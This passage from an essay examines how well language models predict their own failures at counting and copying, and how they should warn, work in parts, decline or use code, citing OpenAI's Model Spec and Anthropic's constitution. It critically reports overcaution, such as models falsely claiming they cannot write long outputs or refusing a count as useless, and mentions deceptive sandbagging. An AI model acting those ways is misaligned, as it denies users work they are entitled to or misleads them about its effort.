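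People also make mistakes when predicting whether they will succeed. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted their success at trivia and at interpreting drawings about as accurately as people did. But *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 18 models it tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored well below 36 human participants in the two groups of tests that cover this kind of self-assessment. One such test asks a model whether it knows how to solve a hard question, then compares the reply with its actual answer.

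### The gap for counting and copying

No published study seems to have asked models to predict their own success at counting long lists. Dai and Fan measured where models lose count, but not whether models can predict this. There also seems to be no such study of exact copying, though that is less certain. The evidence from coding is therefore indirect, and it could make models seem better or worse at predicting counting and copying failures than they are. A programming task can fail for many reasons that are hard to foresee, whereas a long list differs from a short one in an obvious way.

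The nearest evidence comes from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied simple instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum number of words. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rated from 0 to 9 how confident they were of following a given prompt. Their ratings predicted success at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.549 for one model and 0.518 for the other.

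A simple classifier did much better, reaching about 0.76 for both models after training on only 400 examples. It used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to report the result, so the true figure may be a little lower. Even so, the internal state contained some information about the likely outcome before the model wrote anything, and the model's stated confidence reflected little of this information. Similarly, counts can be read from the internal states of models that answer wrongly.

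The available studies of exact length mostly test whether models can judge the length of text that already exists. *LIFEBench* had models add a word count to what they had just written, and *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) gave models their own finished summaries and had them estimate the length. Neither had models predict whether they would hit a target length.

A model's internal states carry some information about how long its reply will be. *How Much is Left?* (2026) estimated the length of replies from the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary language tasks, the error was 12% to 43% lower than a statistical baseline's. The estimates were more accurate during the reply than at the end of the prompt, so they are more useful for noticing that a reply is running long than for declining a request before starting.

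### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

A model can predict its failures well without knowing anything about itself, by recognising that a problem looks hard. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated self-knowledge from this ability by asking each question in two forms, one about the model itself and one about capable AI agents in general. The study used nine sets of tests, mostly of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, and included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

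When the models were given only a description of a situation, their statements about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that the leading models knew more about themselves in particular.

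One of the nine sets measured models' capability in different subjects. A model shown the exact questions predicted its own pattern of results with a correlation of 0.43. The average of other models' actual results predicted that pattern with a correlation of 0.83. Models mostly do worse in the same subjects, so very little of each model's pattern was specific to that model.

Classifiers that read internal states give similar results, with one exception. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal states or those of another model reading the same question. Both kinds did about equally well. This could have been because the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the researchers also looked separately at questions that only one model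 answered correctly. On these questions, classifiers using the model's own states did about 5% better when the questions were factual, but no better when they were mathematical.

This makes sense if a model's internal states reflect whether it has recalled a fact. Counting and copying don't depend on recalling facts, so they seem closer to the mathematics, but Ashuach and colleagues did not test them. Their main models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested larger models and also found little private knowledge of their own correctness. After training, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B could each predict the other's correctness about as well as the other could predict its own.

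A model's behavior may be more informative than the confidence it states. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or search for help first. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. Some of this may reflect how hard the questions looked rather than introspection, but the warning is equally useful to a user either way.

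### Why a model may not know its limits

A model learns about language models mainly from text written before it existed, so anything it has read about how far "ChatGPT" can count describes an earlier system. Text about models miscounting the r's in "strawberry" would make a current model too cautious. Accurate text about how far Claude Opus 4.6 could count would make its successor, Opus 4.7, far too confident, because Opus 4.7 cannot count as far. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise when they need a tool, will likewise need to update its labels for what a model can do alone as new models appear.

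Models also get little feedback in ordinary use. In the contract experiment, each model received immediate feedback on whether its program had worked, but a user who receives a wrong count usually does not know it is wrong and so cannot tell the model.

A prompt doesn't show where a model will start to fail, since a list slightly too long for the model looks much like one it can handle. Limits on following instructions can also be irregular. Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" in otherwise identical prompts could make Qwen3-8B fail on many of them. In their benchmark, GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but it followed all ten versions of an instruction only 78.4% of the time. To predict such failures, a model would need to know how it responds to the exact wording.

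### Judging from the prompt

Failures at counting and copying may still be easier to predict than failures at coding, because much of what makes these tasks hard is visible. A model can detect that a list is long and its items are identical, or that a table repeats itself. A request for the numbers from 1 to 100,000 specifies the size of the job. Applying a rule such as "long runs of identical items are unreliable" takes general knowledge of how language models fail, but no introspection.

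For lists of one kind, such a rule should separate successes from failures very well. In the table of ten lists, the model's confidence falls as the lists get longer, which was enough to give an AUROC of 0.96. Real models' counting accuracy drops abruptly as lists get longer, so ranking lists by length should work about as well for them. That is far better than any of the three models did on Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks.

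The rule also requires a rough idea of how long the list is. A model that cannot count the list can still apply the rule if it can estimate the length, because an estimate is enough to tell 300 items from 30. The open-weight models that Dai and Fan examined still held a rough estimate for lists too long for them to count reliably, although that estimate may not be available to a model when it decides how to reply.

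Choosing the point at which a model should warn that it may fail is harder. Other models' results predict which school subjects a model will find hard, but not how far it can count, because capacities differ too widely. If Claude Fable 5 warned on every list longer than the median capacity of 50 items, it would give false warnings on most of the lists it counts correctly. Under the same rule, a model that loses count at 12 would fail without warning on nearly every list of 13 to 50 items. General knowledge can therefore be a good guide to which requests are harder, but setting a sensible cut-off requires measuring the particular model.

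A cut-off measured on one kind of list may not apply to others, since changing the separator alone can shift a model's limit considerably. Dai and Fan also asked six open-weight models to count one item scattered among others. Without reasoning, the models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily when all the items were the same. A rule based only on the number of items to count would not have predicted these failures.

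## When to answer, warn, work in parts or decline

A model that can roughly predict its failures still has to decide what to do about them. OpenAI and Anthropic each cover this decision in a published document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is more specific because it includes examples of good and bad replies.

### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

In the version of its Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks what can happen when a model is unsure of an answer, from best to worst:

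1. a right answer, stated with confidence
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. no answer
4. a wrong answer with a hedge
5. a wrong answer, stated with confidence

Hedging makes a wrong answer less bad but also makes a right answer less good, so a model should not hedge everything. When a model chooses how to reply, it does not yet know whether its answer is right, so it cannot decide just by ranking these outcomes. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Expressing uncertainty matters more when the model is very unsure or when a wrong answer could do a lot of harm.

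Two of the examples ask for an MD5 hash. MD5 is a fixed calculation that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, and a small change to the text gives a completely different string. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should remember it and give it without a caveat. OpenAI counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model won't have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI wants it to say it is not sure and suggest running a program that computes hashes. Inventing a hash is a violation, though a less serious one if the model adds "I believe".

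A guess is worthless in this case, because a nearly correct hash is no more useful than a random one.

Another user asks for a poem about a walk in the forest in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. The approved reply is a first draft with a note that the model tried to keep to the syllable counts but the user may want to double-check them. The same poem without the note is a violation. The model will probably get a line wrong, but an attempt makes sense because one ten-syllable line doesn't spoil the poem and anyone can count the syllables.

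A third example, a difficult competition problem in mathematics, fits the ranking less well. OpenAI finds only minor issues if the model tries several approaches and admits that none worked, or if it gives a flawed solution but mentions a doubtful assumption. But the reply "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, even though giving no answer ranks above giving a hedged wrong one. Presumably this is because the model made no attempt. Giving up at once is reasonable for the hash of "gremlin", where an attempt would be pointless, but not for a problem that the model might solve.

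OpenAI also prefers everyday language such as "I think" to percentages, unless the user asks for numbers. A warning can still be specific without a percentage. For example, "I tend to lose count somewhere past 90 items" is more useful than "this may not be accurate".

### Long and tedious requests

OpenAI says models should take on laborious work "without complaint or hesitation". In one example, a user asks for every week between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024, written in a set format. The approved reply lists them and notes that the last week runs one day past the end of the range. In the reply marked as a violation, the model claims that it can't list each week, offers to give the number of weeks, and suggests a date calculator.

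The full list has only 23 lines, or a few hundred tokens, so the model can do the work. Recommending a program is an excuse here, though it was the right reply to the request for an unfamiliar hash.

The approved list also contains a mistake, in one of only four weeks that OpenAI printed. Its last week begins on "Mon 4/28", but 28 April 2024 was a Sunday, so that week is eight days long. People rarely check tedious output closely, even when they publish it as an example.

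The most relevant example concerns a file that is too long for one reply. The developer has capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and the user wants every variable in a longer Python file renamed. The approved reply explains the limit, gives the first part of the file and offers to continue when the user writes "continue". OpenAI lists three violations:

- The model starts writing and runs out of tokens in the middle.
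- The model refuses because the output would be too long.
- The model shows the general pattern and abbreviates the rest for the user to fill in.

In the third case, OpenAI counts the reply as a violation even though the model discloses what it left out. Disclosing an omission is not enough when the model could have delivered the whole file over several replies.

A model needs information about its limit to work in parts. OpenAI states that it gives the model this information whenever a developer sets a limit other than the default, but other services may not. Without it, a model can still stop early at a natural break, such as the end of a function, and indicate where it stopped.

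One objection to letting models decline is that they sometimes turn down tedious work that would have fit in a reply, falsely claiming that they cannot write that much. If a model says only that a task is "too long", the user cannot tell whether this is true, so it is better to give a reason the user can check. A model asked to count aloud to 100,000, for example, can state how many tokens the count takes and how many it can write in one reply. The user can then dispute either figure and estimate how many replies the count might need.

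### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is organised around five values and drops most of the style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

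Models still have a duty to be open about uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that care, another of the values, includes doing work people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

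In the 2025 version, the ranking, the hashes and the poem were in a chapter about seeking the truth, while the list of weeks and the long file were in the chapter on style. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance, so its verdicts on the last two examples are best read as its position in 2025. The reasoning behind those verdicts still seems sound, because a user who asks for a whole file presumably wants all of it, and the new version puts even more weight on what the user wants.

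The new version also sorts risks differently. The old one had a separate category for execution errors, in which the model understands the task but makes mistakes carrying it out. Mowshowitz points out that the new one groups these errors with misaligned goals, as failures that originate with the model. He would have kept the two separate. The old distinction suits counting and copying, because a model that loses count at 90 items has still understood the request, and asking the user to clarify it would not help.

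In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows the model to raise considerations a user may have overlooked. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. By this standard, ChatGPT could reasonably tell the man who wanted a count to one million how long it would take. It should not have declined on the grounds that the count would be of no use to him.

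OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version of the Spec. Before the revision, OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That score covers everything from dangerous requests to tone, so it is weak evidence of how often a model responds to a request for an impossible count as OpenAI wants.

### Anthropic's constitution

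*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic) calls for Claude to be calibrated and to make it clear when it delivers less than the user asked for.

Claude must not engage in deceptive sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can while implying that it is doing its best. A model that miscounts a long list because it cannot do better is not sandbagging. Developers need to distinguish the two cases because they require different fixes, but the difference matters less to the user, who gets a bad result without warning either way. A duty to disclose shortfalls covers both cases, but only when the model detects them.

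Askell and Carlsmith also oppose "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and they argue that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did not serve the person, Claude might come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Training a model to attach a disclaimer to every number could plausibly have a similar effect.

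Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules make more sense when errors have severe consequences or when a model's judgment may not be robust enough. Counting seems to meet the second condition. On the tasks researchers have tested, models predict their own success poorly, and a limit measured in advance does not depend on those predictions. A rule such as "do not count more than 80 identical items without a tool" would be crude, but it would prevent many silent failures in a model that loses count at 90.

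### A rule for choosing

Neither document gives a way to weigh the options against each other. A simple calculation can do so, as long as one treats it as an illustration. Let p be the model's chance of success and V the value to the user of a right result. L is the loss from a wrong result that nobody notices, and k is what it costs the user to check. Suppose that a user who receives a warning always checks, and that the check reveals any error but does not fix it. The options are then worth, on average:

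- plain answer: pV − (1 − p)L
- answer with a warning: pV − k
- declining: 0

A warning is better than a plain answer when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the effort of checking, (1 − p)L > k, or equivalently p < 1 − k/L. Declining is better than an answer with a warning when the answer's expected value is less than the effort of checking it, pV < k, or equivalently p < k/V.

Suppose a correct result saves the user 10 minutes, an unnoticed error wastes 40, and a check takes 2. The model should then answer without a warning if its probability of being right is above 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, decline if it is below 2/10 = 0.2, and answer with a warning in between.

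| Chance of success | Plain answer | Answer with a warning | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.5 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | −15 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | −35 | −1 | 0 |

These invented numbers agree with OpenAI's ranking. A right answer is worth 10 without a warning and 8 with one, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −2 with a warning and −40 without. The order stays the same as long as the effort of checking is greater than zero but less than both V and L.

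The calculation also shows why a model may need to warn even when it is usually right. At a 90% chance of success, the one unnoticed error in ten answers wastes more time than checking all ten would take. If an unnoticed error wasted just 4 minutes, the model would need to warn only if its chance of success was below 50%.

The rule assumes an accurate estimate of p. Models tend to be overconfident, so success rates measured on similar tasks are safer to use than a model's own estimate. If a model estimates p at 97% when it is really 60%, it will answer plainly, which is worth −10, whereas a warned answer would have been worth 4.

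Setting the value of declining at zero is consistent with Askell and Carlsmith's point that failing to help usually has a downside, because V already measures how much better a right result is than none. A model that declines at a 50% chance of success gives up the 3 minutes that a warned answer would have saved on average. The calculation leaves out any further harm from declining, such as the time a user loses arguing with the model. If that harm came to more than 2 minutes, a warned answer would always be better than declining.

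A refusal can also save the user time if it suggests a method that would work. If that method would save 6 minutes, an answer with a warning is better only if it saves more than that on average, which with these numbers requires a chance of success above 80%.

### When users ignore warnings

The least realistic assumption is that users always check after a warning. Suppose that only a share a of them do, while the rest use the answer as it is. A warned answer is then worth

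pV − ak − (1 − a)(1 − p)L.

The point at which a warning becomes better than a plain answer is still 0.95, since a warning that people ignore does no harm in this calculation. But the point below which the model should decline rises steeply:

| Share of users who check | Decline below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 0% | 80% |

If one user in ten ignores warnings, a model with a 30% chance of success should decline rather than answer with a warning. A developer who assumes every user heeds the warning and checks the answer will therefore let too many bad answers through.

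Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. At a 94% chance of success, the rule still calls for a warning, although 94 of every 100 such warnings would be false. Each warning makes sense on its own, but a user who sees dozens of them will probably stop checking and miss the real errors too. The rule can account for this by adding a penalty for every warning. If that penalty is 2 minutes of the user's time, the model should warn only when its chance of success is below 90%.

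How much harm excessive warnings do is unknown. OpenAI advises against excessive hedging, disclaimers and repeated apologies because they make conversations less efficient and can seem condescending, but it does not quantify the effect. Given this uncertainty, models should keep warnings rare and specific. If a model warns about its count of a 400-item list but never about lists of 12, the warning gives the user some information, which a standard line under every reply would not.

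### Repeating a word forever

For a request to repeat a word forever, p is zero, so under the rule as stated, the model should decline. This is too strict because the rule counts only complete success, and a few hundred copies may be all the user wants for a joke, a test or filler text.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model that cannot follow an instruction should say so and then follow the remaining instructions. If a user asks for a word to be repeated forever, the model could write a paragraph of the word and add that every reply has to end. Filling the whole output limit would be worse because it would cost more, take longer to read and risk the drift into unrelated text that affected older models, without making the repetition endless.

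Offering to continue is also less useful here than with the long Python file, because endless repetition has no end that the user could reach by asking for more parts. If the user needs a particular amount of filler text, asking how much would be more helpful.

The model should also be careful about how it describes what it has written. If it reports that it has repeated a word 300 times, that count may well be wrong.

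### Counting 400 items

For a list of 400 identical items, p depends almost entirely on the model. Based on Dai and Fan's tests, p is close to zero for the median model and presumably no higher than 20% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on would probably be right. With the invented numbers above, the median model and Claude Fable 5 should decline, while Claude Opus 4 should include a warning with its answer unless its success rate at that length is above 95%.

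But a 2-minute check is not realistic for this task, because a person checking the count by hand has to count all 400 items. If checking takes as many minutes as a right answer is worth, a warned answer can never be better than declining. In general, warned answers are worth giving only if k is below VL/(V + L), which is 8 minutes here. Above that, the model should answer plainly if p is greater than L/(V + L), which is 80% here, and otherwise decline.

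Checking may be easy if the user can paste the list into a spreadsheet or run a short program, but that check gives the right count, so the model's answer adds nothing. The rule depends on checks finding errors without fixing them, which may hold for a flawed proof but not for a count. The most useful reply for most models is therefore to tell the user how to get the count, or for the model to run the program itself if it can.

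Working in parts does not help much either, at least if the response gives only the amount completed. For example, a count of the first 40 letters is of little use if the 40th letter is not marked. Partial work is useful when the user can find where it stopped, as with a list of names or the long Python file.

An approximate answer may be better. OpenAI recommends round numbers, words such as "about", and ranges for quantities that a model is unsure of. An answer of "a few hundred" would help someone who wants to know whether a list has closer to 40 or 400 entries. But a range has to be wide enough to cover the model's likely errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100, so "about 297, give or take five" would be nearly as misleading as "297".

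### Copying a dosage table

A user pastes in a table of drug doses and asks for an exact copy in another document. An unnoticed error could injure someone, so L is far larger than in the other two cases. OpenAI gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error and says models should express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high.

If L is 4,000 instead of 40 and the other numbers stay the same, the model should warn unless its chance of a perfect copy is above 99.95%, which means fewer than one faulty table in 2,000. Few models could be shown to meet this standard. A model that makes one error every 10,000 tokens on average, with each error independent of the others, would copy a 1,000-token table perfectly only about 90% of the time.

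If every user checked, a copy with a warning from that model would be worth about 7. If 5% of users ignored the warning, the copy would be worth about −12, and the model should decline unless it had at least a 96% chance of a perfect copy. With stakes this high, the value of a warning depends almost entirely on the few people who ignore it, so adding "please double-check" to the end of the table is not an adequate safeguard.

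Checking by eye is also slow and unreliable, so the reply should make it easy to check the copy with a program. If the model copies the table, it should warn the user not to use the copy until a program has compared it with the original. It could also suggest copying and pasting the original, which takes seconds and involves no retyping.

If the table is too long for one reply, the model should give the exact range of rows it has copied, such as 1 to 60 of 140. Every dose in such a table is essential, so OpenAI's advice to omit uncertain details that are not essential does not apply. If the model cannot read an entry, it should mark the cell as unreadable.

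OpenAI has a similar example with a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. The approved reply is that the model can't quite make out the label, followed by a request for the name of the medication. Guessing that the pills are ibuprofen is a violation, and so is a bare "I can't answer that."

### When a program reads the output

Many replies go straight to a program, and a warning can break the program or get lost. OpenAI asks models to assume by default that they are talking to a person. But if a developer supplies a fixed output format or asks for just the code, OpenAI asks the model to produce exactly what the developer requested and nothing else.

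For example, a model might be asked to add type annotations to a short function that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list but returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should add the annotations and leave the bug in place. In a chat, it should also point out the bug, but if the developer has asked for only the modified code, it should not mention the bug.

That bug was the developer's own, whereas a miscount is the model's error, and the developer has no other way to learn about it. OpenAI's rules do not clearly settle what a model should do when a developer asks for the number of a's in a long list as a single integer. Context can override the guideline on expressing uncertainty, and a request for a bare integer might well do so. But OpenAI also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and only an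 explicit instruction can override that rule. The second rule seems the better guide, because developers who ask for a single integer want their program to work, and few of them would want a guess presented as an exact count.

OpenAI gives guidance for requests that a model cannot answer in the required format without breaking a more important rule. If the format includes a way to refuse, the model should use it. Otherwise, it should break the format and refuse in text. OpenAI's example is a yes-or-no question about whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either answer could reveal private information, so the model declines in a sentence. The same approach would work for a count that the model is very likely to get wrong.

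When a program reads the output and a warned answer is not an option, the rule has only one threshold. A plain answer is better than an error signal when pV > (1 − p)L, which with the first set of numbers means a chance of success above 80%. A model with a 60% chance should therefore return an error to the program, although in a chat it should give the answer with a warning. If the program would use a wrong number in a thousand further steps, L is larger and the threshold is higher.

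Developers can make it easier for a model to report that it can't answer by including an error signal in the output format. A request for a count could allow either an integer or an empty value, with a field for the reason. Using a special number such as 0 or −1 to mean "unknown" is risky because a later step may add it to a total. A separate confidence field would work somewhat like a warning, since the program could send doubtful cases to a person, but it would only be as reliable as the model's confidence estimates.

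When the format has no error signal, a refusal in words usually makes the program fail, and someone will probably notice. But some programs take the first number they find in a reply. If the model writes that it tends to lose count at around 90 items, the program will record a count of 90, so a refusal in this setting should contain no numbers.

Programs often repeat a failed request automatically, which makes sense for a dropped connection but not for a task that the model can't do reliably. Suppose that a model given a list that is too long for it correctly returns an error 90% of the time and guesses otherwise. A program that tries up to 20 times and accepts the first number it receives will end up with a guess 88% of the time. The error signal should therefore distinguish temporary faults from tasks that the model can't do reliably, so that the program retries only after temporary faults.

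## Using code, numbering and smaller parts

A short program can do many of these tasks exactly. If a list of letters is in a file, one line of Python counts it:

`open("list.txt").read().count("a")`

A program can handle 12 items or 12 million. It can also copy a file, compute the hash of an unfamiliar word, or write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, which make a text file of about 6.9 megabytes. The model only has to write the program, which takes a few dozen tokens however large the job is.

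Code helps only if the data stays out of the text that the model writes. The program has to read the user's file directly and deliver any long result directly, for example as a download. A model that retypes a million numbers from the program's output into its reply runs into its output limit again.

Code alone cannot carry out requests that need judgment. To find out how many of 400 customer reviews complain about delivery, a person or a model has to read them, because a search for the word "late" would miss some complaints and include unrelated remarks. The model could write a label next to each review's number, and a program could then count the complaints and check that every number from 1 to 400 appears once.

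### Retyping the input into a tool call

Users often paste a list into the chat, and a code interpreter may have no access to the chat. The model then has to copy the whole list into the tool call before the program can count the items.

Dai and Fan tested this step separately. They gave two models the same kind of comma-separated list as in the counting test, along with a tool that recorded the sequence it received. They forced each model to call the tool and told the model to copy the list exactly, without asking for a count. Then they compared the number of items in the recorded list with the number in the prompt.

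One model, with a counting capacity of 352, copied lists exactly up to 420 items. Beyond that it left out whole blocks, so its lists were 50 to 200 items short. The other had a counting capacity of only 89 but copied exactly up to 448 items, after which it duplicated material. Its lists ran "up to 475 items long", which probably means up to 475 items too many. The capacities match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

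Retyping the list for a program would therefore let the second model count lists about five times as long as it can unaided, while the first model could count lists only about a fifth longer. A list of 400 letters is within both boundaries, but the first model's margin is not safe because such boundaries can vary between scans.

When a list is beyond what the model can copy accurately into code, the program returns an exact count of the wrong list. This is arguably worse than an ordinary miscount, because the user sees working code and a computed result and has even less reason to check. A model could also write code that builds a string of 400 a's and then counts them, but that program only returns the number the model typed in.

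Dai and Fan point out that a tool avoids the problem if it receives a reference to the stored input instead of a retyped copy. For example, the software around the model could save each message as a file and give the model the file's name, so the model would only have to write that name. Similarly, a program can load 500 numbers from a data file, so the model doesn't have to write them in the code. Developers have to build this into their products, but a user can often get the same result by uploading a file instead of pasting its contents.

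### Numbering as written memory

A model can count the items in a list without running code by writing each one out with a number, as in "1 apple, 2 banana, 3 cherry". At each step, it adds one to the last number and copies the next item from the original list. The running total is in the text, so the model doesn't have to track it internally, and the final number is the answer.

Ait Hou and colleagues found that having models write out the items before counting them works well for short lists of different words. Without that step, OLMo 2 32B almost never counted lists of 10 to 15 words correctly. Rewording the question did not help, even when it mentioned a tool, because the model still had to produce the count by itself. When asked for the number of arguments it would pass to a tool, Qwen 2.5 32B still did about 90 percentage points better on even lengths than on odd ones.

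Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the standing instructions that the company places at the start of conversations in its Claude apps. In the October and November 2024 instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model that it could count words, letters and characters accurately only if it "writes a number tag after each requested item explicitly". The model was to do this for small counts. For a large text, which the instructions did not define, it was to tell the user that it could give an approximate count but would have to copy out each item to avoid errors.

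The February 2025 instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the numbering but dropped the advice about large texts. The May 2025 instructions for Claude 4 no longer mentioned counting, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to count this way. These instructions never applied to developers who used Claude through its API, and Anthropic did not publish figures on how well they worked.

Numbering helps much less with identical items, because nothing in the original list shows which one the model numbered last. The model counts up reliably but has no reliable way to tell when to stop, and many numbered sequences in Dai and Fan's tests did not end where the list did.

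The number of tokens that numbering requires does not explain this failure. Writing each item out once takes three or four tokens, whereas six representative models used between 9 and 230 tokens per item on lists they could still count. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised counting capacity, but they tried little besides reasoning and long stretches of neutral text, so a well-designed numbering prompt might still help somewhat.

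Line numbers in the original text are far more useful. If software numbers the lines of a table before the model receives it, the model can read the total off the last line. The three models Dai and Fan tested could look up an entry correctly in tables of every size tried, up to 1,000 entries. Line numbers should also help a model keep its place when copying a repetitive table, because no two lines would be the same.

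### Counting down to an exact length

When a user asks for a text of a certain length, the model knows the target in advance and can count down to it. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, had models write a numbered marker before every word. A four-word text looks like this:

`<4>The <3>rain <2>stopped <1>today. <0>`

The prompt explains the format, gives a correct example and shows typical mistakes, such as stopping early or writing several markers in a row without words. The model stops after `<0>`, and a program removes the markers. At each step the model only has to write the next lower number and then a word that continues the text.

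Xie and Lee tested the method on 11 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The table shows how often six of them hit the exact word count on two tasks, with a plain request and with the countdown. The first task was to write free text of 1 to 1,000 words, and the second was to answer 175 varied questions, each with a required length.

| Model | Free text, plain | Free text, countdown | Questions, plain | Questions, countdown |
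|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 7.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 2.3% | 40.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 46.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% | 6.3% | 33.1% |

According to the abstract, GPT-4.1 scored more than 95% on the questions, but the paper's results table lists 74.9%. Even the lower figure is a large improvement.

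The gains were less consistent in Chinese, where the models counted characters. GPT-4.1 reached 53.7% on free text, but DeepSeek-V3 reached only 1.0%. On English free text, the countdown helped o4-mini hit the target more often, but its average miss grew from 4% to 48% of the requested length because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers.

Longer texts remained difficult. On *LIFEBench*, whose targets go up to 8,192 words, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact hits from 4.5% to 39.1%. Each marker takes at least three tokens and each word at least one, so 8,192 words need at least 32,768 tokens, GPT-4.1's entire output limit. But most of the failures on this benchmark were only one word short, because the model had run a marker and its word together.

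Xie and Lee lowered the marker by one each time because a larger step would make the model count the words in between. To support this, they had the 11 models count the words in short sentences, and average accuracy fell below 20% at ten words. The smallest step is still the safest choice, but the test probably makes the models look worse than they were, since it asked for the number of "tokens" and a model could reasonably have counted its own tokens instead of words.

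Writing with markers can also make the text worse. When o4-mini scored the answers to the questions on a ten-point scale, GPT-4.1's average fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When GPT-4.1 first wrote a normal draft and then rewrote it with markers in the same reply, its average rose to 5.33 and 66.9% of answers had the exact length. Asking for repeated revisions raised the average to 5.78, with 67.4% of answers at the exact length, but took about eight extra calls per answer.

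### Splitting a task into parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) attribute failures on large counts to the limited number of layers in a model and propose splitting the task into smaller, independent counts.

Suppose a prompt contains 400 letters in ten marked groups of 40. A model that can count to 89 can count each group and add the results, but it needs to be very reliable on each one. If it counts a group correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. At 95% per group, that falls to 60%.

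The groups have to be marked before the model starts. To divide an unmarked run of 400 letters into groups of 40, the model would have to find the 40th letter, then the 80th, and so on, which it cannot do reliably. Models do try this in their reasoning. In 95 of the wrong answers whose reasoning Dai and Fan examined, the model handled the full groups correctly but got the size of the last, incomplete group wrong.

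A program could mark the groups, but it could just as easily count the letters. Splitting is more useful when the input already has parts, such as pages or numbered rows, or when the task needs judgment, as with the customer reviews.

For copying, smaller parts help mainly because a program can check each part and have the model retry any that contain errors. If a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, three attempts at a whole 1,000-token text give it a 75% chance of at least one perfect copy. If it copies ten parts of 100 tokens instead, with up to three attempts at each, the chance of a perfect copy rises to 99%. The benefit would be smaller if a confusing passage caused the same error on every attempt.

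### Checking a copy with a program

A program can quickly compare two texts character by character. A comparison tool such as `diff` also lists the lines that differ, so a user can see that a copied table lacks rows 61 to 100. The check needs a rule for harmless differences, such as line endings or trailing spaces. For values copied into code, the program should compare the whole sequence in order, not just check that each value is present.

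The program must read the source itself. If the model retypes both the original and the copy into the comparison, the same mistake can appear in both and the check will pass.

Checking a quoted passage is harder than checking a whole file. A program can easily test whether the quotation occurs in the document, but a quotation that stops too early also passes that test. The faulty copy abbb of the string abbaabbb would pass too, because the original ends in those four letters. To catch such errors, the program needs the passage's correct start and end points, which can come from clause numbers, for example.

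A program that knows a passage's boundaries could also insert the passage. A model writing a legal memo could put a placeholder where clause 7 belongs, and the program would copy in the text. Unlike CopyGen, this requires no change to how the model generates text.

Length and numbering are just as simple to check. A program can count the words in a draft and return the number to the model for revision, or confirm that a numbered list has no gaps.

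### Deciding when to call a tool

All of this is useless if the model answers without calling the tool, as when ChatGPT's voice mode did not pass on the question about "seventeen". The calculation used earlier for warnings shows how low the bar for a call should be. With a right answer worth 10 minutes and an unnoticed error costing 40, a plain answer with probability p of being right is worth 50p − 40. A program that always gets the right answer but takes c minutes is worth 10 − c. Calling it is therefore better when

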